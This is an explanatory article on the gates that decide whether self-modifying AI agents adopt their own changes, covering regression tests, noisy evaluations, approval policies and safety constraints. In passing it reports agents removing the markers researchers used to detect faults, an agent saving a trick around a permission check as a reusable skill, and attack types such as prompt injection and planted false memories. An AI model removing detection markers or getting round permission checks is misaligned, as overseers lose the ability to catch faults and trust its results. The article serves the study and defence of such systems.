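# Regression tests and safety checks as gates on self-modifying AI systems

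## How self-modifying systems decide which changes to keep

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own instructions, code, tools or memory, or to its underlying neural network. Most current examples are agents, programs in which a large language model carries out tasks by running commands and calling software tools. Because the model can write software, it can also rewrite the agent's own code.

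Some of the changes an agent proposes will help, but others will break things that used to work. Developers therefore place a gate between proposal and adoption, which is a rule, with its tests, for deciding whether the modified version replaces the current one. A gate usually includes regression testing, the long-standing programming practice of rerunning earlier tests after every change. It may also include safety checks, which set conditions the system must meet no matter how much better it has become at its job.

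### What the system can change

A self-modifying AI system can edit its weights, its harness, or the training procedure that produces the weights. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and that the system's neural network uses to compute. The harness consists of the prompts (standing instructions in ordinary language), code, tools and memory around the network that let a text-producing model take actions.

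The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2026) represents the state of an agent after $t$ rounds of change as $A_t = (S_t, H_t, \theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is assets such as memory and tools, $H_t$ is the architecture that controls how work proceeds, and $\theta_t$ is the weights. The survey orders these from shallowest to deepest, with deeper changes able to influence more decisions and harder to trace or reverse. For example, a programmer can delete a bad line from a memory file in seconds, but finding which weights cause a bad behavior is a research problem.

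Most of the experiments with gates change only the harness. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for this: it avoids retraining, it works with commercial models whose weights the developer cannot access, and people can read the harness's text and code and compare versions.

Zhou and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving only if it keeps an update to its own parts and later work uses that update. An agent that only repairs a faulty program has changed the program, not itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that both find a way around a permission check. One retains nothing, while the other stores the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score for the task, and uses the skill again in later work. Only the second agent has modified itself, and a gate based only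 on the task score would have approved the change.

Some systems also allow edits to the modification procedure itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) identifies Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as two such designs. A gate inside the editable part would protect very little, so Wei and colleagues keep the final scoring, the verification of outcomes and the records behind them outside what a candidate may edit.

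### One turn of the loop

Suppose a coding agent has a slow tool for searching a project's files for text. According to the agent's logs, several tasks failed because time ran out during a search. The agent writes a new version of the tool that skips folders full of automatically generated files. The agent with the old tool is the incumbent, and a copy with the new tool is the candidate. The change does not yet affect the incumbent's users.

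The candidate first runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot reach the live system. There it runs a test suite of, say, 50 searches in sample projects. For each search, a programmer has written down which files the tool should return. This stored answer is the oracle, meaning whatever is used to judge whether an output is correct or safe. An oracle can also be a program, a person or another language model. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026), a pipeline for releasing new versions of agents, uses fixed checks such as unit tests (small automatic tests of single pieces of code) where they exist, and a language model's judgment where they do not.

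Let the gate in the example be this: adopt the candidate if it passes every case that the incumbent passes and finishes the suite sooner. Zhou and colleagues write the adoption step, for a single candidate $\tilde{A}_{t+1}$, as

$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the gate accepts the candidate,} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The incumbent stays unless the candidate earns its place. Whichever version survives is the starting point for the next proposal.

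The gate can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance occurs when it passes a change it should have blocked. For example, one user might keep hand-written settings in a folder whose name looks like that of a generated one. If the new tool skips that folder and no case in the suite contains anything similar, the gate accepts the candidate. The gate can also reject a good tool, which is a false rejection. This could happen if the new tool finds all the right files but lists them in a different order, and the test compares the lists line by line. These errors need different repairs, because a missing case caused the first and an over-strict oracle caused the second. Demanding more of every candidate would reduce false acceptances but usually increase false rejections.

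When the user notices the missing settings, the operator can roll back by restoring the old tool from a saved version. This repairs the agent but doesn't undo what it did in the meantime. If it overwrote a file because it could not find the settings, the file remains overwritten. Wei and colleagues add that recovery has to cover memory, stored skills and caches as well as code. Otherwise, a note that the agent wrote to itself while the faulty tool was in place, such as "this project has no settings", would remain after the rollback.

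Real systems depart from this pattern. The loop in *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates checkers for agent tasks, starts with a mechanical check of the edit's form. If the edit fails, the loop keeps the existing version without doing a full run. A model proposed the edits in rounds 1 to 11 and 26 of the 32 rounds, and the researchers designed the rest. The edits from rounds 15 and 25 were each adopted for only one of the benchmarks.

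Some changes are hard to test in isolation. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent proposes rules for its own conduct, and the system tests them by replaying earlier cases. Over 16 runs, the agent proposed 2,306 rules, of which the system promoted 1,244 and retired 1,062 (about 46%). Four of those runs used Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where a replay would have meant rebuilding the whole task environment for each candidate rule. The gate had no way of testing the rules in those four runs and retired none, so the lack of retirements is not evidence that the proposals were better.

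### A gate that demands proof

The strictest gate in the literature is also one of the oldest. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The program $p$ begins with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever anyone knows about the environment, and a utility function. The usual choice of utility is the expected sum of future rewards $r$ until the end of the machine's life $T$:

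$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right],$$

where $s$ is the present state of the machine, $Env$ that of the environment, and $\mu$ a probability distribution over how the environment will respond. The searcher generates pairs, each made up of a piece of rewriting code and a proof, until some proof establishes that running the code now yields higher utility than leaving $p$ as it is. The machine then runs the code, which may replace any part of $p$, including the searcher.

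If $p$ is left unchanged, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. The value of leaving $p$ unchanged includes that possibility, so a rewrite that improves on the current program does not qualify if waiting is worth more. This is the basis for Schmidhuber's claim that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources.

If its axioms are true, a gate of this kind accepts only changes that improve expected value, though such changes can still turn out badly. Its only errors are rejections of good changes. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and Schmidhuber concedes that the Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Because its time and memory are finite, it also misses improvements whose proofs are too long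 to find.

For an agent built on a language model, almost no change can be proved beneficial in advance, because nobody has axioms from which to derive its effect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a tool that runs tests. Whether it helps a coding agent depends on the model's training and on the setting, and it may just confuse the agent, even though it seems bound to help.

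### A search that relies on benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with experiments. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, starts from one simple coding agent with a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It scores each new version on coding benchmarks, mainly SWE-bench.

*SWE-bench* (2023) collects 2,294 problems from real reports and fixes in 12 Python projects on GitHub. For each problem, a model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to edit the code to solve it. Tests that the model does not see then check whether the edit works. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers filtered to include only solvable problems.

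The machine keeps an archive of agents and picks a parent from it in each of 80 iterations. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes a feature request for one general improvement. The parent implements the request in its own code to produce a child, and the machine tests the child on the benchmark. The separate model also sees the hidden tests for the failed task when it writes the request. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes for memorised answers and report finding none.

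To enter the archive, a child only has to compile and retain the ability to edit a codebase. The paper's general description refers to empirical evidence that a new version "enhances performance", which suggests a minimum score or at least a gain over the parent. But the detailed method and the pseudocode contain no such condition, so low-scoring agents stay in the archive. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the generated agents had the basic editing ability and entered regardless of score, while the rest failed the functional check.

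The score does its work later, in the choice of parents. An agent that solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children receives the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

and its chance of selection is proportional to $w$. An agent that solves half its tasks and has ten working children gets a weight of about 0.045. One that solves only a fifth, with no working children yet, gets about 0.047, so the machine is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent.

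The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The improvements included finer-grained file editing and a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best. With a newer language model, the same harness changes raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. However, the Polyglot harness added little more than a percentage point under two other models, which is weak support for the paper's claim that its gains carry over between models.

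In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored below its parent twice, at iterations 4 and 56. A variant of the system that always built on the best agent so far reached only 39.7%. Another variant, which kept no archive and always built on its latest version that could still edit code, ended at 23.0%. One SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues measured the spread between repeated runs only on the cheaper Polyglot, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain. The ordering still makes sense, because a search that can never accept a lower score will sometimes get stuck.

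### Ranking candidates and choosing what runs

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses its benchmark as a search score, ranking candidates to focus the search on promising ones. A gate decides what runs next. The same number can serve both purposes, but the requirements differ. For example, the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by a measure of an agent's whole clade, which is the agent together with its descendants. A high score on this measure may be an excellent reason to generate new variants from an agent, but it does not justify deploying that agent.

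Wei and colleagues make the same distinction between archiving a candidate and adopting it. An archived candidate remains available for further search, but it is adopted only if it is also promoted into the system that handles later tasks. A developer can therefore keep weak or odd candidates for exploration and still apply a strict gate before anything reaches users. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy any of the agents they produced.

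The archive still needs some protection, because every parent runs to write its children's code, and even a low-scoring or misbehaving parent does so with whatever access it has. The experiments therefore ran in sandboxes with time limits, and the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents lay outside the code that the agents could modify. These precautions were reasonable, since Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some agents in a side experiment removed the markers that the researchers used to detect a fault.

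### Explicit acceptance rules

Several systems from 2026 return to a single current version and define in advance what a candidate must achieve to replace it. AgentDevel has one official version and one candidate per round, which Zhang's pipeline either promotes or discards. The gate weighs the cases that a change fixes against those it breaks. Zhang sets no universal threshold, so a developer who adopts the method must choose how much breakage to tolerate. Other systems from that year still aim for a proof-like guarantee but use a statistical certificate instead of a proof, as *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed.

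Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, do write the threshold down. The language model and the evaluator stay fixed while the agent edits its own harness. Each round runs the incumbent on two sets of tasks. From the failures in one set, the "held-in" tasks, the system works out recurring patterns, and the same model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one pattern. The model never sees the records of runs on the "held-out" tasks. If $\Delta_{in}$ and $\Delta_{ho}$ are the changes in pass rate on the two sets, the gate accepts an edit when

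$$\Delta_{in} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{ho} \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(\Delta_{in}, \Delta_{ho}) > 0.$$

To qualify, an edit must raise at least one of the two rates without lowering the other. If no edit qualifies, the system keeps the current harness. If several qualify, it merges them into the next harness, and the algorithm as printed lists no separate test of the combination before the system adopts it.

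In all nine pairings of a model with a benchmark, the final harness did better than the first on both sets. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for instance, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's held-out pass rate rose from 23.8% to 38.1%. This gate is stricter than the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, which admits any variant that still functions, but it compares only totals. An edit that fixes three held-out tasks and breaks three others leaves $\Delta_{ho}$ at zero, and the gate will accept it if the held-in rate goes up.

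## Regressions and the rules that block them

A regression is a case that the incumbent handles and the candidate does not. The idea comes from ordinary software engineering, where a repair to one part of a program often breaks another. *SWE-191*, in NASA's software engineering handbook, requires regression testing on the agency's software projects. The accompanying guidance advises keeping tests that once exposed an error. For safety-critical code, it calls for repeating all the safety tests, even after a minor change.

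The gate in the search-tool example blocked any candidate that failed a case the incumbent passed. That rule suits conventional programs, but gates on AI agents often compare only average scores, as Self-Harness does.

### How an average hides regressions

Suppose a test suite has $N$ cases, and a candidate fixes $F$ of them and breaks $R$. The pass rate changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{F - R}{N}.$$

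A gate that depends only on $\Delta$ treats a candidate with 14 fixes and no regressions the same as one with 42 fixes and 28 regressions, even though the second breaks cases that people may have relied on.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied regressions in image classifiers, which they called "negative flips". They compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both networks labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each network was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other causes new errors on about 5.2% of the test images without changing accuracy. Even moving from AlexNet, an early network, to the much more accurate ResNet-152 caused new errors on 3% of the images.

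Yan and colleagues tried to prevent these flips by training the new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one got right. In one experiment this cut the share of negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to robustness against attack, which can also get worse in an update. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes training methods that cap the rate of negative flips, and notes that researchers now use the measure for new versions of language models.

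### A gate that counts flips

AgentDevel, Zhang's release pipeline for agents, applies the same case-by-case comparison at the gate. Let $p_t(x)$ be 1 if the incumbent passes case $x$ and 0 if it fails, and let $p_t^{RC}(x)$ be the same for the candidate. The regressions and fixes are the two sets

$$P2F_t = \{x : p_t(x) = 1,\; p_t^{RC}(x) = 0\}, \qquad F2P_t = \{x : p_t(x) = 0,\; p_t^{RC}(x) = 1\},$$

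where P2F stands for pass-to-fail and F2P for fail-to-pass. The regression rate is the size of the first set divided by the number of cases the incumbent passes. The fix rate is the size of the second divided by the number it fails. Yan and colleagues divide by all cases instead, so the two measures are not interchangeable. A candidate that breaks 28 of 700 passing cases in a suite of 1,000 has a regression rate of 4% by Zhang's measure and 2.8% by theirs.

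Each candidate change comes with a statement of the kinds of failure it should fix. The gate also uses a "hit rate", which measures how well the actual fixes match that statement.

Zhang reports eleven rounds on StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use. The third candidate produced 42 fixes, more than any other, along with 28 regressions. A rule based on the average would have accepted it, because it passed 14 more cases than the incumbent. The flip rule rejected it because of its regression rate of 4.0% and hit rate of only 0.41. The eight candidates that the gate accepted produced a total of 142 fixes and 25 regressions, so accepting this one as well would have more than doubled the number of regressions.

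However, round 3 is the only round in which the two rules give different results. The gate also rejected the candidates in rounds 7 and 11, but a rule on the average would have rejected them too, because the first broke 15 cases and fixed 9, and the second broke 3 and fixed 2. A simple ceiling on regressions doesn't explain the decisions either, since the candidate rejected in round 11 had a regression rate of 0.4%, lower than the 0.7% of the candidate accepted in round 2. Without a fixed threshold, it is hard to tell whether a candidate with 42 fixes and, for example, 12 regressions would have passed.

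Zhang also ran the pipeline with and without the flip rule on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites:

| | With the flip rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 214 | 230 |
| Regressions | 18 | 95 |
| Regression rate | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Bad releases | 0 | 4 |
| Final test score | 34.2 | 35.0 |

The flip rule prevented most of the regressions, but the agent built without it scored slightly higher on the final test, 35.0 to 34.2. That 0.8-point difference doesn't show much, because the paper's main results give the full pipeline a score of 35.5 on WebArena, 1.3 points above its 34.2 in this comparison.

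The fall in bad releases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang defines a bad release as an accepted update whose regressions exceed a preset threshold, so a rule that rejects updates with many regressions will reduce bad releases almost by definition. The version without the flip rule has no rejection rate, which suggests that it accepted every candidate. If so, the experiment compares the flip rule with no gate and cannot show how a gate based on the average would have done. The gate also ran on the development cases that the edits were meant to fix, which invites overfitting. The final agent passed 78.5% of those cases. This single preprint reasonably supports the claim that screening for regressions reduces them on the screened cases, but it provides little evidence about whether users end up with a better agent.

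### Regressions that come from chance

Counting flips works best when a version always passes or always fails a given case, but language-model agents are usually less consistent. Suppose two identical agents each pass each of 100 tests with probability 0.9, and a developer runs each agent once. On each test, the first agent passes and the second fails with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The developer should expect about 9 regressions and, likewise, about 9 fixes, even though the agents are identical.

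This is a problem for both kinds of gate. A rule that allows no regressions would accept the identical copy only if none of the 100 tests went from pass to fail, which has a probability of $0.91^{100}$, or about 1 in 12,500. A rule that accepts any rise in the average would accept the copy about 45% of the time.

The amount of noise depends on how consistently the agent passes each test, which the average does not show. If an agent always passes 90 of the tests and always fails the other 10, its average is again 90%, but two identical copies will produce no flips. Tests that the agent passes about half the time produce the most flips, since each has a one in four chance of showing a false regression.

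Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs. They ran each agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. An unchanged agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it would both succeed and fail on about 37% of them.

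Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. In one example at this setting, two runs of the same agent produced identical text for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then phrased the next step slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task. In a flip count, this difference would appear as a regression or a fix, depending on which run came first.

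If the developer in the example with 100 tests runs every test five times and counts it as passed when at least three runs succeed, the expected number of false regressions falls from 9 to about 0.85. But the majority vote also hides some real damage, because an agent whose chance of success on a test drops from 0.9 to 0.7 will still pass the vote 84% of the time. For an agent whose results vary between runs, it makes more sense to define a regression as a fall in the probability of passing. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses this kind of definition, replacing the question of whether an agent passed with whether it passes with sufficient probability.

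Estimating such probabilities precisely takes many runs. With the typical variation in their data, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a developer needs about 9 full runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs of each, or 36,000 task attempts on SWE-bench Verified. Many comparisons use far fewer. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) examined combinations of coding agents and models and found that, with three runs each, the weaker combination came out ahead in 28 to 44% of possible draws.

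A developer can also measure the noise directly by comparing the incumbent with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If the incumbent shows nine regressions against itself, nine regressions from a candidate are not evidence of harm.

### Paired comparisons

Tests also differ in difficulty, and this adds a second source of noise. If the incumbent happens to get an easy set of tests and the candidate a hard one, their scores will differ for reasons unrelated to the change. A paired comparison avoids this by running both versions on the same tests and looking at the difference on each one. If $A$ and $B$ are the results of the two versions on a randomly chosen test, then

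$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B).$$

The more often the two versions pass and fail the same tests, the larger the covariance between their scores and the smaller the noise in the difference. This should help gates, because a candidate is usually a lightly edited copy of the incumbent.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of the problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a difference of 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Either pairing the results or averaging over repeated runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

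Repeated runs cannot make up for a shortage of tests when the tests are meant to represent a wider range of work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison with five tasks and three runs per task. Averaging the repeats left only five paired observations, and the test statistic of 2.41 fell short of the 2.776 needed for significance. If a developer cares only about the cases in the suite, the choice of cases adds no noise, and repeated runs are enough.

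Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a gate on paired comparisons. The agent in their experiments edits a document of instructions for a language model that itself stays fixed. The gate counts the fixes $w$ and the regressions $\ell$ and ignores the cases where the two versions agree. If the edit made no difference overall, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, so the gate calculates how often chance alone would produce at least this many fixes:

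$$p = \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}\left(w + \ell, \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \ge w\right].$$

Eight fixes and no regressions give $p \approx 0.004$, which is strong evidence of improvement. Five fixes and three regressions give $p \approx 0.36$, which is hardly any evidence. AgentDevel's third candidate had 42 fixes and 28 regressions, which gives $p \approx 0.06$, so even a developer who didn't mind regressions would have had some reason to doubt the gain.

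A significance test alone does not limit regressions. An edit with 300 fixes and 100 regressions would pass easily. SAGE therefore lets the developer weight each regression $\lambda$ times as heavily as a fix, and accepts an edit with $w$ fixes and $\ell$ regressions only if $w - \lambda\ell$ is positive. With $\lambda = 2$, AgentDevel's third candidate scores $42 - 56 = -14$ and fails. The significance test also becomes stricter, requiring fixes to make up reliably more than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of fixes and regressions combined. A separate cap limits the share of previously solved cases that an edit may break.

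Wang and colleagues compared this gate with one that accepts any rise in the average score, using the same method of proposing edits and the same budget. They tested four language models on five benchmarks. Under the average rule, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases the agent already solved. SAGE lowered this rate in 19 of the 20 model-benchmark combinations and matched it in the other. It also produced a higher final score in all 20, by 8.73 points on average. The paired criterion alone, without the significance test, accounted for 6.20 points of that gain.

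This is better evidence than the AgentDevel experiment because it compares against a real gate based on the average. It also suggests a benefit in final performance, where AgentDevel showed a slight loss. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a harmful edit, once accepted, stays in the document and affects every edit built on it. However, the significance level in their guarantee applies only to one comparison between two fixed versions, and the gate reuses the same validation cases for every edit, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in the series is higher (error budgets address this).

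A developer who lacks the resources to track individual cases might protect groups of them instead. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) proposes a gate that rejects a change if any protected capability is too likely to drop by more than a set tolerance. But the version in its experiments used only one overall pass rate, so they do not test the more interesting part of the idea, which is protecting each capability separately.

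### Small losses that add up

Because a rule of no regressions would reject even an identical copy, a practical gate has to tolerate some apparent loss. The tolerance can be small and still do damage over many updates. If twenty updates in a row each lose 1% of the performance of the version before, the last version retains

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82,$$

or about 82% of the original performance. Each step may be too small for an ordinary test run to detect. Comparing the latest version with the original would reveal the decline, but a gate that compares each candidate only with its immediate predecessor never makes that comparison.

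*GUARD* (2026) proves that the average score cannot fall under a gate that accepts only measured gains. That score is the system's own review score on the tasks used for gating, so experiments still have to test whether accuracy holds up on other tasks.

Drug regulators call this kind of decline bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If every new drug only has to come close to the one approved before it, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first.

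In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether the same could happen with medical software that keeps learning. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software without a new review for each update if they followed a change protocol approved in advance. It had not specified what rule the protocol should use to accept updates.

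In their framework, replacing model $f$ with model $f'$ is acceptable if

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \;\text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \;\text{ for at least one } k,$$

where each $m_k$ is a measure of performance and $\epsilon_k$ is the loss tolerated on it. The simulations used sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition that the software detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that the software clears), with a margin of 5 percentage points on each.

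This rule permits a steady decline. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. The rule allows both updates, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

### What the approval policies did

Feng and colleagues simulated several policies that differ mainly in which earlier version a candidate must match. "Blind" accepts everything and "Fixed" accepts nothing. "Baseline" compares each candidate with the original model, and "Reset" compares it with the latest approved one. A fifth policy, BAC ("bad approval count"), requires the candidate to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far.

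In the first simulation below, the proposed models declined in the alternating way just described. In the second, they improved for 15 time steps, then switched between declining and improving every ten steps. In the third, the developer retrained a model on a growing set of patient data. The figures are averages over 50 repetitions, and the counts exclude the original model.

| Policy | Steady decline: updates, final sensitivity | Rise and fall: updates, final sensitivity | Growing data: updates, average sensitivity over time |
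|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0; 0.788 | 0; 0.697 | 0; 0.574 |
| Blind | not reported | 98; 0.711 | 38; 0.922 |
| Baseline | 1.2; 0.779 | 42.4; 0.749 | 21.1; 0.845 |
| Reset | 8.9; 0.715 | 2.7; 0.801 | 3.5; 0.840 |
| BAC | 1.0; 0.778 | 1.9; 0.799 | 2.2; 0.825 |

Under steady decline, Reset approved about nine updates. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, and specificity fell by a similar amount. Baseline, which compares candidates with the original model, prevented most of this decline but did badly in the second simulation. The original model in that simulation was weak, so almost any later model could beat it, and Baseline approved updates that lost earlier improvements. Comparing candidates with every approved version protected against both problems.

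BAC also limits mistakes due to chance. It counts an approval as bad if the new model is not acceptable relative to some earlier approved model, and in these simulations it kept the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps to at most 0.2. BAC tests each candidate against earlier versions, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Each series of tests uses part of the 0.2 allowance, which becomes available again when the series leaves the window. A variant, BABR, increases the allowance when a new version proves clearly better than the best one so far, so a developer with a record of real improvements gets faster approvals.

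The main drawback of this protection is delay. In the simulation with growing data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95 or slightly more, but BAC took longer to get there, and its average over time was 0.825, compared with 0.922 for Blind. In another simulation, the developer always proposed a model 4 points better than the current one on both measures. BAC approved about 3 updates and had an average sensitivity of 0.753, while Blind approved 18 and had an average of 0.790. Accepting everything is the best policy if every proposal is an improvement, so how much delay is acceptable depends on how often the developer proposes something harmful.

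Feng and colleagues don't think an automatic policy can maintain both strict error control and quick approvals indefinitely. With an unlimited window, BAC would keep using up its allowance without regaining any, and would eventually lose almost all ability to approve improvements. They suggest that human experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

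Their error guarantees rely on new patient data collected after each proposal, and a gate that reruns a fixed test suite has no such data. The guarantees also assume that the patient population stays much the same. In a simulation where two models kept overtaking each other in performance, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while keeping the original model gave 0.773.

Feng (2020) tried to relax the second assumption in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*. This later policy uses incoming data to learn how readily to approve updates, and it can abstain from making a prediction for a fixed penalty $\delta$. If conditions change only by a limited amount at a time, its expected average loss stays below $\delta$ plus a chosen margin. In simulations, it abstained more often when performance drops were common and approved good updates quickly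 when conditions were stable. The guarantee is useful only where the penalty for abstaining is low enough, for instance where a doctor can take over the case.

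## Safety constraints that no gain can offset

Most of the gates described so far let a candidate make up for its losses with gains. AgentDevel accepts a few regressions if there are many more fixes, and SAGE lets the developer decide how many fixes a regression is worth. This makes sense when the losses are failed tasks of roughly equal importance, but less sense when the agent has started to help with fraud or to open files it has no permission to read. For such cases a developer can set a safety constraint, which every accepted version must meet no matter how much it gains elsewhere.

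### One candidate under two rules

Suppose a coding agent rewrites its own instructions. The current version solves 60% of the tasks in a test suite and passes all 40 safety tests, each of which gives it an opportunity to open a file without permission. The new version solves 75% of the tasks but opens the file in two of the safety tests, so it passes 95% of them.

One possible gate combines the task score $T$ and the safety score $S$ into a single number, with a weight $w$ on safety:

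$$\text{score} = (1 - w)\,T + w\,S.$$

With $w = 0.3$, the incumbent scores 0.72 and the candidate 0.81, so the gate accepts the candidate. A gate with the constraint "no forbidden file in any of the 40 tests" would reject the candidate even if it solved every task.

Raising the weight increases the task gain needed to offset a violation. With $w = 0.8$ the candidate loses, 0.91 to 0.92, but another candidate with the same two violations and a task score of 85% would win with 0.93. The weight would have to exceed about 0.94 before no possible gain in this example could offset even one violation. Setting it that high is an indirect way of writing a constraint, and the developer would have to recalculate the weight whenever the number of safety tests changed.

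A constraint can allow some violations, such as at most one in 1,000 tests, as long as the limit does not change when the task score rises. A limit set relative to the incumbent would let small losses add up, as they did under the Reset policy. Gong and colleagues recommend comparing successive versions with the same evaluator in the same environment and measuring each kind of harm separately.

If a safety check averaged over harms, an improvement on one could offset a decline on another. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing set of defences called SafeHarness against five kinds of attack. On average 17.1% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate was 4.9% when attackers tampered with the agent's tools and 29.8% when they planted false memories.

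A gate can apply fixed limits first and then a weighted score. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) first rejects any candidate that lets a new attack succeed, gives more practical help with harmful requests, or becomes much worse at ordinary tasks. It then ranks the remaining candidates by a weighted score, so trade-offs happen only among versions that meet the limits.

### What the checks examine

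The most common safety check is a behavioural suite, which puts the agent in risky situations and judges what it does. RedCode-Gen, for example, contains 160 requests for malicious code, which a safe agent should refuse. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments where the agent can use tools. AgentDojo tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while doing a harmless task.

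Checks on tool use have to look at the whole record of a run. In one AgentDojo case that Mao and colleagues describe, two versions of an agent both booked the hotel the user wanted, and only the intermediate steps showed that one had repeated an attacker's recommendation of a different hotel.

The result also depends on which answers the oracle counts as safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade answers on one benchmark from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful) and counted everything below 5 as safe. A grade of 4 means the answer contains explicitly prohibited content, so a gate with this oracle could accept a good deal of harmful material. Even with a perfect oracle, a test suite only samples the agent's behaviour, so ruling out a rare violation takes a very large number of passed tests.

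Another kind of check limits which parts of the system may change. Gong and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might be allowed to propose new skills but not to edit the security tests or expand its own permissions. A program can enforce such a limit by inspecting the proposed edit, without running the agent. But a change to a permitted part can still be harmful, and two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

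Finally, a developer can require invariants, which are properties that must hold in every version and, ideally, in every state the system can reach.

### Invariants that every release must keep

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies this idea to Antahkarana, a software platform for running agents. An agent's language model may propose any action. A component called the control ring allows or blocks each proposed action, and issues a single-use token specific to each one it allows. The parts of the software that affect the outside world reject any action without a token.

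The central invariant is that no action happens without a valid token. Two supporting invariants are that an agent takes no further action after a supervisor's order to pause or stop arrives, and that no token works twice. For each new capability, Soni writes the acceptance tests before the code and reruns all the earlier tests with the new code.

To check the three invariants, Soni wrote a simplified model of the control logic. A program visits all 291 of the model's reachable states, whereas an ordinary test suite leaves most situations untried. A faulty checker might report success whatever it was given, so Soni also built three deliberately broken models, which allow an action without a token, an action after a stop order and the reuse of a token. The checker found all three faults, with sequences of 4, 8 and 5 steps. If a later version of the checker misses one of them, the release fails.

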